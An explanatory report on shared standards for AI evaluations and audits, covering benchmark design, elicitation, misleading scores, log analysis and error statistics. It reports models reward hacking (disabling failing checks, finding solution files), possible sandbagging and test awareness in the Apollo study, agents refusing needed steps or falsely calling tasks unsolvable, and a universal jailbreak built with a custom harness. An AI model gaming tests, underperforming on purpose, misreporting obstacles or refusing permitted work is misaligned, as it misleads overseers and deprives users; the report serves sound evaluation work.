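# Shared standards for evaluating AI systems, and their use in commercial audits and independent research

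## Evaluations, audits and standards: the basic ideas

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies that build AI evaluate their own products. Commercial auditors and independent researchers evaluate these products too. Commercial auditors work under contract for a fee, usually paid by the company whose system they check, and deliver a finding that customers, insurers or regulators can rely on. Independent researchers choose their own questions and decide what to publish. The two groups often use the same tests.

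Since 2025, governments, AI companies and evaluators have been writing shared standards, meaning written rules that several organisations use to run, score or report evaluations. This work is at an early stage. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to one common type of test. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft is meant for technical staff at AI developers, businesses that deploy AI and outside evaluators, so NIST apparently expects one method to serve quite different users.

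### Testing an assistant

Suppose a software company sells a chain of hardware shops a customer-service assistant that answers shoppers' typed questions. Above all, the assistant must not give unsafe advice, such as telling someone to use bleach and then an acidic limescale remover in the same toilet, which releases chlorine gas.

The assistant is built on a language model that the software company rents from a large AI developer. The company has added its own instructions, a search function over the shops' product sheets and a filter that blocks some answers. Evaluators call the language model the model and the finished product the system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives a reason for distinguishing them. A fault that causes a bare model to make up a historical fact can cause a customer-service chatbot to make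 up a refund policy, and a model with excellent scores on a public leaderboard may still fail once a business has added its own data and filters.

The shops want to know how prone the assistant is to giving unsafe advice. This tendency is the construct, the ability or behaviour a tester sets out to measure, and it cannot be observed directly. A tester can write 500 questions of the kind shoppers ask about chemicals, ladders and wiring, decide which answers count as unsafe, and count the unsafe answers. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. A benchmark score can misrepresent the construct. If the 500 questions name every chemical correctly, but real shoppers write "the blue stuff under the sink", the assistant may do well on the benchmark and still give shoppers unsafe advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network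 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define the construct before they test, acknowledge what the definition leaves out and, for a customer-facing product, use prompts and tasks close to the real ones.

The protocol is the full set of operating choices: which questions to include, how to word them, what settings to use, how many attempts (trials) to make at each question, and how to score the replies. One of these choices is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions while it works on a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions. A model may finish a long task with this harness but fail to finish it with a simpler one. In the hardware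 shops' case, a tester who connects directly to the rented model, without the product sheets and the filter, has not tested the system that shoppers use.

Documents use the word "evaluation" differently. The International Network uses it for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity. OpenAI treats an evaluation as one measurement within a wider assessment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the word to include measurements of the organisations behind AI systems.

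### Audits, certificates and who issues them

To judge an AI system by a count of its unsafe answers, somebody has to decide how many are too many. Most of the vocabulary for that step comes from a field much older than AI, in which inspectors check boilers, toys and factories. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. An assessment can also show that it does not fulfil them.

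An audit is one way of doing this. The auditor gathers relevant information about an object, evaluates it objectively and determines how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. The object may be a product, a service, a process or a management system, so a reader who learns only that a company "passed an audit" doesn't know what the auditor examined. An audit of the assistant might include the 500-question benchmark, a reading of the complaint logs, and a check on the company's claim that its filter runs in every shop. Brundage and colleagues call the last of these verification, which means confirming a specific claim.

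In ISO/IEC terms, a statement that the assistant meets the requirements is a declaration if the software company issues it and certification if a third party does. In accreditation, an authority attests that the certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of work. A laboratory's accreditation certificate therefore concerns the laboratory and is not evidence about any chatbot.

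The software company's own tests are first-party checks, even if a consultant under its control runs them. The hardware chain's tests before purchase are second-party checks, because the chain has an interest as a user. ISO/IEC also counts regulators and consumer groups as second parties, because they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The definition does not mention money, so a laboratory that the software company pays can count as a third party if the company does not control it. Whether a laboratory stays free of control when its income comes from the companies it checks depends on the facts of each case.

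AI auditing has adopted these terms faster than the arrangements they describe. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of AI systems, found that over half of the documents did not explicitly specify the auditor's role and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe the research literature better than auditing firms' work for clients. The meaning of "audit" is also unsettled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks on the technology and prefers "assurance" for checks on both the technology and the process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

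### Three kinds of standard

The word "standard" is similarly ambiguous. A standard may cover how to carry out a test, how to report one, or how to manage an organisation, and a company could truthfully advertise that it "follows the standard" in any of these senses.

Test-method standards set out how to choose a benchmark, design a protocol, run it and look for faults. The International Network's guide is one of these, if "standard" includes voluntary guidance. The guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. Two laboratories could follow it exactly and agree that the assistant gave ten unsafe answers, but the guide would not help them decide whether ten is acceptable.

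Reporting standards cover what an evaluator has to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, says the aim is to give others enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. OpenAI's proposed list includes the claim under test, the exact system tested, with its harness and safeguards, the number of attempts and amount of computing allowed, and the checks for misleading scores. A report on the assistant would have to state which version the tester used and whether the filter was on. Reporting standards overlap with standards for test methods, and NIST's draft covers both.

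Management-system standards cover the organisation. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). It sets requirements for leadership, planning, risk and impact assessment, performance review and continual improvement, and a company that meets them can obtain a certificate from an outside body. To comply, the software company might list unsafe advice as a risk, put someone in charge of it and review it every quarter. It could do all of that in good faith while the assistant continued to give unsafe advice, such as recommending bleach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate attests to a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI that controls physical machinery, gives the same interpretation of the standard.

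This limit also applies to ISO 9001, the older and well-known quality-management standard. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement from the international bodies for accreditation and for standards, explains that ISO 9001 sets requirements for a firm's management system and not for its products. The two bodies do expect a certified firm to deliver conforming products consistently, so the certificate is indirect evidence about those products. The gap between what a certificate covers and the product itself may be wider with AI. The European Union's Joint Research Centre observed that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the EU's AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals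 and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires.

A good test result doesn't show that a company has a good process, either. An assistant can pass a well-designed test even if the company behind it has almost no process, and the company may switch to a newer model the next month without anyone repeating the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. A report can also disclose every detail of a worthless test, though the disclosure lets readers see that the test is worthless.

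None of these standards sets the criterion that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute sees no universal threshold for AI systems and suggests either naming the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, or comparing the system with its earlier version, human performance or similar products. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can take their criteria from the company's own policies, from law or from industry practice. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue of criteria for individual systems from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, whose headings include fairness, transparency, reliability and data protection. Even with such a catalogue, someone still has to decide what level is required, such as how much reliability a hardware shop needs.

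### The auditor's question and the researcher's

In the earlier example, where ten of 500 answers were unsafe, suppose that eight of the ten concern mixing cleaning products. The auditor only has to determine, for someone who will rely on the answer, whether this version of the assistant, with this filter, meets the stated criteria. The assistant fails if the contract with the shops rules out any dangerous mixture, even though 98% of its answers are safe, but it passes if the contract allows 3% unsafe answers overall. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US agency for telecommunications and information policy, lists fitness for purpose in the intended, likely or actual setting among the first things an audit should establish. One organisation that commented to the agency wanted audits to be as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry, because auditors could face liability for false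 assurance.

A researcher with the same ten answers asks what is true of such systems in general. They might ask whether assistants make mistakes more often on household chemistry than on wiring, or whether the fault lies in the product sheets or in the rented model, in which case every product that uses the model may share it. Answering these questions requires many assistants, and it hardly matters who sells them. The researcher can also question the criteria. For example, the scoring rule may catch false statements but miss answers that merely omit a warning, in which case 98% was too high. An auditor may suspect the same, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of accepting the company's choices. But an audit finding still has to refer to requirements that existed beforehand, so an auditor who rewrites them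 midway has started doing research instead.

Audits and research both benefit from a common method, most obviously because it makes results comparable. METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of harnesses for each batch of estimates. OpenAI notes that when METR enlarged the suite and changed its software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. Readers can then attribute differences in scores to the systems rather than the test. A shop chain choosing between two assistants needs this as much as a researcher comparing thirty.

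A shared method also saves work. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and government agencies to rely on shared audits instead of each evaluating the same AI system alone. The International Network points evaluators to software packages with many public benchmarks already installed. The more people use a test, the more of its mistakes they find. OpenAI considers broken test problems, such as those with wrong answer keys or missing files, common enough that evaluators should treat them as a standard risk. A researcher who publishes a correction to the 500 questions improves every later audit that uses them.

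An auditor who uses a common test risks applying one that does not fit the product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute finds that results from deployed systems depend so heavily on context that evaluators struggle to compare them across deployments. A company that knows the questions can also tune its assistant to them. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a metric becomes a target, people optimise the metric and lose sight of the outcome behind it. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They also describe an expectations gap between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor agreed to do.

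Researchers who adopt an agreed method risk studying only the questions it suits. The International Network warns that automatic scoring leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a plainly false statement about bleach is much easier to flag than a falsely reassuring tone, and a field that has settled on checking for false statements may stop looking for false reassurance.

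Some of these interests conflict. Researchers want the 500 questions to be public so that others can find mistakes in them. An auditor wants to keep at least some of them hidden from the company, and the International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test. The Network also advises in its guide that scoring should always be the same across the systems being compared, while prompts and settings may have to vary with what the evaluator wants to learn. This suggests that scoring is easier to share, but it does not settle the choice of construct and criteria, access to the system, payment or publication. It is still unclear how much of the method auditors and researchers can share and what they must keep separate.

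## Designing a test that can support a claim

The two most detailed documents on how to design and run an AI evaluation are NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, and a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. Both describe much the same steps. An evaluator states a purpose, defines what to measure, chooses a benchmark and fixes a protocol. The evaluator then adjusts the set-up until it shows what the model can do, runs the test, keeps records and looks for faults.

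NIST took comments on its draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and had not announced a final version by early December. The Network built its guide on the draft, so the two overlap heavily. The Network wrote for third-party evaluators rather than NIST's broader audience, and gave more advice on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do.

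### What the guides leave out

The Network covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It assumes that the evaluator will use an existing benchmark, and most of its advice concerns capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find weaknesses, and tests of propensities (how likely a system is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves out AI agents, expert judgement of professional-level work, studies of whether AI makes people better at a task (uplift studies) and a newer type called open-world evaluation. It does not cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. The Network notes that much of its advice still applies to agents, and it refers readers to NIST's draft, among others, on designing the harness and the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works.

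These exclusions matter for auditors. The hardware shops in the previous section wanted to know how prone their assistant was to giving unsafe advice. The guide doesn't cover that test, both because it measures a propensity and because the tester had to write 500 new questions for it. Much of the advice still helps, but an auditor who cites the guide as the basis for such a test is applying it beyond its scope.

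Other documents may fill some of the gaps. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a separate NIST draft with a four-stage method for organisations building their own assessments. NIST opened a draft on uplift studies for comment until February 2027 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is short for super intelligence. The Network will give particular attention to agents in its next guides, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

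### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the software company that makes the shops' assistant is choosing between two models to rent. This is a question about capability, and the guide fits it well. The Network asks the evaluator to write down the purpose first, because it affects every later choice. Here the purpose is to pick the model that better recognises dangerous combinations of household products.

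The evaluator then defines the construct in terms that a test can use. For example, the construct might be whether the model, given the names of two products sold in shops, correctly states whether mixing them is dangerous. This definition excludes ladders and wiring. If the construct has several parts, the Network recommends measuring them separately. A model might answer questions about the chemistry correctly and fail only because it cannot identify a product from its brand name, and a single combined score would not show which part caused the failure.

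Which mistakes matter most also depends on the purpose. The Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may want to avoid missing any strong candidate, while another may want to filter out everyone who is underqualified, so the two should score the same software differently. In the shops' case, a false alarm about two harmless products is far less serious than a missed warning about bleach.

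The evaluator next surveys existing benchmarks. The Network wants the evaluator to record whether each one measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts the outcome of interest. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft also distinguishes direct measures from proxies. A public chemistry exam would be a proxy in this example. A model that balances equations well may not be able to identify the ingredients of a limescale remover, so the evaluator would need evidence that the two abilities are correlated.

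The evaluator should also read some of the questions, because a benchmark's title is a poor guide to its contents. If all 500 questions are variations on bleach and acid, they provide much less evidence than 500 independent questions would. A benchmark is called saturated when it is too easy to separate the models being compared. If both models score 97% on the exam, for example, the company can't use it to choose between them. Human scores help evaluators interpret low scores, since without them nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong or a poor result.

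The Network treats automatic grading as a choice that evaluators should justify. Those who use it should compare the software's grades with human grades on a representative sample. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, changing or involve a person. Judging whether a mixture is dangerous meets the first three conditions, but judging whether an answer is too reassuring probably does not.

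The Network's glossary also recommends preregistration, a practice from other sciences in which researchers settle their methods before they collect data. In AI evaluation, this means approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work begins on the model under test. Preregistration protects against the temptation, for both auditors and researchers, to decide which scores count after seeing them.

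### Tuning a test without spoiling it

A protocol contains dozens of small settings, many of which can change a score. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's answers are. The Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers, usually raises both scores and costs. The choice of provider can also affect scores, because two companies may offer the same model with different limits on text length, or one may have compressed it to save money.

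With so many settings, a model can score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may misread an ambiguous instruction or give a correct answer in a format that the grading software rejects. In elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation, evaluators remove such obstacles by trial and error. They change the wording, rerun the test and see whether the score rises, but this process can also raise a score by luck.

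Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of the instructions, and the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly with any of them. On 100 questions, the scores will typically vary by about five percentage points either side of 60%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 69% on average. A tester who picks that version and reports 69% overstates the model's accuracy by nine points, because the same version would score about 60% on 100 new questions.

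The remedy is to tune on one set of questions and report results from another. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests dividing a benchmark into three non-overlapping sets. The evaluator reads answers closely and tries things out on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning and uses only for the final result. With 500 questions, the sets might contain 5, 370 and 125.

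This division leaves fewer questions for the result. If a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, a tester should expect only two or three unsafe answers in 125 questions, which is very little evidence for or against a safety claim. The percentages are only a starting point. A footnote in the Network's guide explains that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller part of it. That seems better for rare failures, since it leaves most of the questions for the result.

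The Network also wants a record of every setting that the evaluator tried and discarded, with reasons. Without one, a reader cannot tell how many protocols the evaluator tried before settling on the final one. An auditor testing a finished product has less to tune than a researcher, because the company that sells the product controls its instructions. But the company may have tuned them on the same questions, in which case the score has the same fault even though the auditor did nothing wrong.

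### Matching the harness to the claim

How hard an evaluator should push a model depends on what the result is supposed to show. OpenAI divides evaluators' claims into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each.

| Claim | Harness | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a system can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible one for that system | What a capable user would reasonably spend |
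| Comparison: one system does better than another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The same for every system |
| Safeguard: the protections hold against a certain attack | The one that the strongest credible attacker of the chosen type would use | What that attacker could afford |

For capability claims, a weak harness produces a score that is too low. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model practises attacks over many steps. The model did better when the harness used compaction, a method of keeping the important information as a long session grows.

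The budget can matter just as much. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a cyber range evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at 100 million. Such a result describes what a model did with one harness and one budget, and OpenAI recommends calling it a lower bound on the model's capability. Other kinds of task may gain less, as OpenAI expects the effect to be strongest where success is easy to verify, which is the case in much cyber work.

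When a tester can repeat attempts, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt costs $20 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs about $1,000 on average. A criminal may easily be able to afford that, despite the low success rate.

To compare systems, by contrast, the evaluator needs to hold the harness constant. OpenAI notes that changing the harness on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, altered both the scores and the costs. But a shared harness can still suit one model better than another. OpenAI acknowledges that optimising a harness for every task and system would be ideal, but considers this impractical at present. If evaluators do compare systems with individually optimised set-ups, it wants them to label the result accordingly.

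An evaluator testing safeguards has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past them on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. The experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that reapplied the method at every turn and after every block. A test that used only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim. A test with an unlimited budget would make some safeguards look too weak, because one that only a very rich attacker can defeat may be good enough for many purposes.

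OpenAI has an interest in some of this advice. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, arguing that many users will work that way. It also offers the open-source version of Codex as an example of a fixed harness for comparing coding agents. The argument about users is sound for OpenAI's own models. But in a comparison between companies, a harness designed by one company may favour that company's models, so an evaluator would want to repeat the test with at least one other harness.

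The three categories also omit propensities, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. OpenAI has no settled view of how the choice of harness affects propensities. For the hardware shops, the sensible choice is surely to test the finished assistant exactly as shoppers use it.

### Running the test and keeping records

The Network advises trying the test on a few items first, to find bugs and missing logs before spending much money. It recommends using established software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which already handles queries, errors and logging. The Network also advises giving each edition of the test a version number, so that others can trace a result to the exact code that produced it.

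At this stage the evaluator should also check that the model is working properly. A provider may have changed its configuration, or a laboratory running its own copy may have set it up incorrectly, and an average score will not necessarily reveal either problem. The Network suggests using the exploratory items to see whether results roughly match those published by the developer or others. With only two to five items, this check can detect only large faults. Five items could not reliably distinguish a working model that gets 80% of questions right from a faulty one that gets 60% right, because on average the first would answer four correctly and the second three. An evaluator who seriously doubts that the model is working needs to test it on more items.

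The evaluator should keep the scores and complete logs, including the model's inputs, its outputs and anything it did to its environment. If another model graded the answers, the Network also wants logs of the grading. Each log needs a label stating its purpose, because a debugging run and a final run may look identical months later.

### How a score can mislead

Even a careful protocol can produce a misleading score. One cause is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend. The Network's examples include a model looking up a benchmark's answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, and switching off the software checks that its work was failing.

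A test's result can depend heavily on what evaluators count as cheating, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and when METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower figure is safer to quote, but it could be too low, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. OpenAI wants reports to show which successes the evaluators disqualified and why, so that readers can judge those decisions.

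Evaluators can check for reward hacking by reading transcripts, especially of surprising successes, and using software to search the rest. They can also help prevent it by blocking internet access when a task does not require it and by inspecting the sandbox for stray answers before the model starts.

Contamination also raises scores, and it can happen long before the test if the questions, or close variants of them, are in the model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Internet access during the test creates the same problem, and Smith reports that NIST considers the decision to allow it particularly consequential. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*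 describes a NIST programme that tests models on blind data, which developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

Broken tasks can distort a score. Missing files and wrong answer keys lower it, while a solution left in the project's history raises it by making the task trivial. To find broken tasks, evaluators can look for error messages about missing tools and for odd patterns, such as a model that solves the hard tasks and fails the easy ones.

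Refusals lower a capability score but are little evidence of what a model can do. A model with strong safeguards may decline a hacking exercise that it could have completed. OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether this happened and how many samples it affected. In a test of safeguards, the same refusals count as successes. An evaluator therefore cannot decide how to score a refusal until it is clear what claim the test is meant to support.

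The hardest threats to check for arise when a model recognises that it is being tested. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task.

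Those scores suggest that the model did not sandbag. Apollo also read the reasoning traces, the records of the model's intermediate steps. In 52% of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. In counterfactual samples the figure was 0%. A model that suspects a test for sandbagging has a reason to answer honestly whether or not it would sandbag elsewhere, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. They are still evidence, because almost half of the samples lacked these signs. But the Network warns that a model may be aware of a test even if its traces don't mention one, and describes measuring such awareness as an open research problem.

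Some signs that a task is a test are easy to remove once somebody finds them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. AgentHarm's error messages showed the test files' full path, including a folder called "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

### Reading the logs

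Most of these checks depend on someone examining what the model did, and a single evaluation can produce more logs than anyone has time to read. The closest thing to a shared method for this work is a paper by Dubois and colleagues at METR, the RAND Corporation, the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations. It divides the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate the scanner and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions.

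The paper follows one case through all seven steps. The researchers ran Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. They ran the full set ten times, for 400 attempts in all. The scores were unexpectedly low, which, without the logs, would have suggested that the model was bad at these challenges.

The researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that the agent had sometimes declined to take a necessary step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They searched the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and found a few more cases. But models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords. So the researchers asked a language model to classify each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the model sometimes continued the security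 challenge instead of grading the transcript, and they had to rewrite its instructions.

To validate the scanner, Dubois and colleagues compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples, and they matched 99.0% of the time. The comparison also showed that their categories had missed a behavior in which some models gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was faulty. The researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal to include this, then reran the scanner and compared it with the validation set again.

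That last comparison has the same weakness as a prompt tuned on reported items. The validation set helped shape the new definition, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of how the scanner will do on other logs. A fresh sample would have been a better check, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends human review of logs that the evaluator has held back. It also recommends deciding at the start whether the goal is a more accurate evaluation, a prediction of real-world performance or the discovery of dangerous actions, because each requires a different standard of proof. It identifies missing context, such as instructions or actions that the harness never recorded, as the most common obstacle.

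Dubois and colleagues report that scanners can lose track of details in the middle of long transcripts, flag things that are not there, and favour longer answers or answers from models like themselves. Asking a scanner to cite the relevant lines helps, because a person can then look them up. The researchers aimed for a validation set of a quarter of their data, but they list how large it should be as an open question.

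The paper distinguishes two uses for the results, which correspond fairly well to the work of auditors and researchers. Sometimes one finding is enough to act on. If a scanner finds a loophole in a task, or a transcript in which the hardware shops' assistant recommends mixing bleach with acid, somebody should fix it, and no statistics are necessary. A general claim about how models behave needs a comparison with a baseline, a systematic count across all the transcripts, and a test of whether the pattern could be chance. Dubois and colleagues warn against basing such claims on striking examples. An auditor could therefore stop reading much sooner than a researcher who uses the same logs and scanner.

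### What a standard can fix

Some of these practices apply to any claim. Evaluators should keep the test items used for tuning separate from those used for reported results, apply the same scoring rules to every system they compare, check automatic graders against human judgments, keep full logs, and look for the known threats. A standard could require all of this of both auditors and researchers, and an outsider could verify most of it from the records.

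A standard cannot sensibly prescribe a single harness, budget, prompt or safeguard setting. The right choice depends on whether the test supports a capability claim or a comparison, and a budget that is generous today may soon be too small. If a standard had set the budget for cyber tests at 10 million tokens, everyone who followed it would have missed the improvement the UK AI Security Institute found at 100 million.

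A standard can attach conditions to each claim. Evaluators who say one model beats another would have to give both the same budget. Those who say a model cannot do something would have to show that more effort had stopped improving the score, or describe the score as a lower bound. OpenAI's scheme already works roughly like this for its three kinds of claim. Propensity claims still have no equivalent conditions, which is awkward for auditors of consumer products.

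Cost limits how much any standard can require. A small auditing firm can't read thousands of transcripts for every client, and the Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritise. According to UK AISI's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation proposes that evaluators decide which results would change the decision at hand, begin with light tests, and go deeper only where those tests find something. This approach suits an auditor whose client has a specific decision to make. Researchers often don't know in advance what decision their work will inform, so they may need to keep more logs and run more trials than an auditor would under this approach.

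## Calculating scores and stating uncertainty

After dealing with cheating, broken tasks and refusals, evaluators usually average the scores and report a percentage. The same model would get a slightly different percentage if it answered the same questions again, and perhaps a very different one on other questions of the same kind. Few published results include an estimate of how large these differences could be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

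### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. If a tester asks the hardware shops' assistant 400 questions about household chemicals, benchmark accuracy covers those 400, and generalized accuracy covers all the questions of that kind that shoppers might ask.

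The right choice depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only performance on those questions matters. Similarly, a contract with the shops could list 50 dangerous mixtures that the assistant must always warn about. But a claim that the assistant is safe for shoppers is about generalized accuracy, as are most research claims about what a model can do.

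The error calculations differ because chance enters in different places. With benchmark accuracy, the only chance is in the model's answers, since it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the tester happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score that covers both:

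variance = B/n + W/(n × k)

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of trials per question. B, the between-item variance, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W, the within-item variance, measures how much its answers to the same question vary. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. With enough data, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the first term drops out, leaving W/(n × k).

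In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, 1 trial each | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 400 questions, 4 trials each | 1.02 | 1.77 |
| 400 questions, unlimited trials | 0 | 1.44 |
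| 1,600 questions, 1 trial each | 1.02 | 1.25 |

The second and fourth designs both use 1,600 answers, but the one with more questions is clearly better for generalized accuracy. Extra trials reduce only the second term of the formula, so they cannot make up for having few questions. They also don't correct for questions that differ from what shoppers really ask.

Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. Miller examined MGSM, a benchmark of 2,500 maths questions made up of 250 problems, each in several languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when the questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 when the calculation accounted for the grouping by problem. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

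Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more consistent, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In a true-or-false test, the model may then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, W falls to zero but B triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single trial is unchanged, but all of it is now in B, which more trials cannot reduce.

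Some leaderboards publish the narrower kind of interval without making clear what it covers. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of those tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that these intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but that they overlapped for all 16 after allowing for the choice of tasks and harness. The published intervals are reasonable for those 89 tasks but too narrow for judging which model is better at computer work in general.

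### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a typical version, each AI model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. On the usual scale, a gap of zero means a 50% chance, and an AI model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. The method is called "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed quantity and the question difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Treating the difficulties this way lets the evaluator draw conclusions about questions that were not in the test.

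The NIST team tested this on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy, the GLMM gave much the same scores as ordinary averaging, with narrower intervals. NIST also found that the textbook calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some models may differ significantly from each other on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

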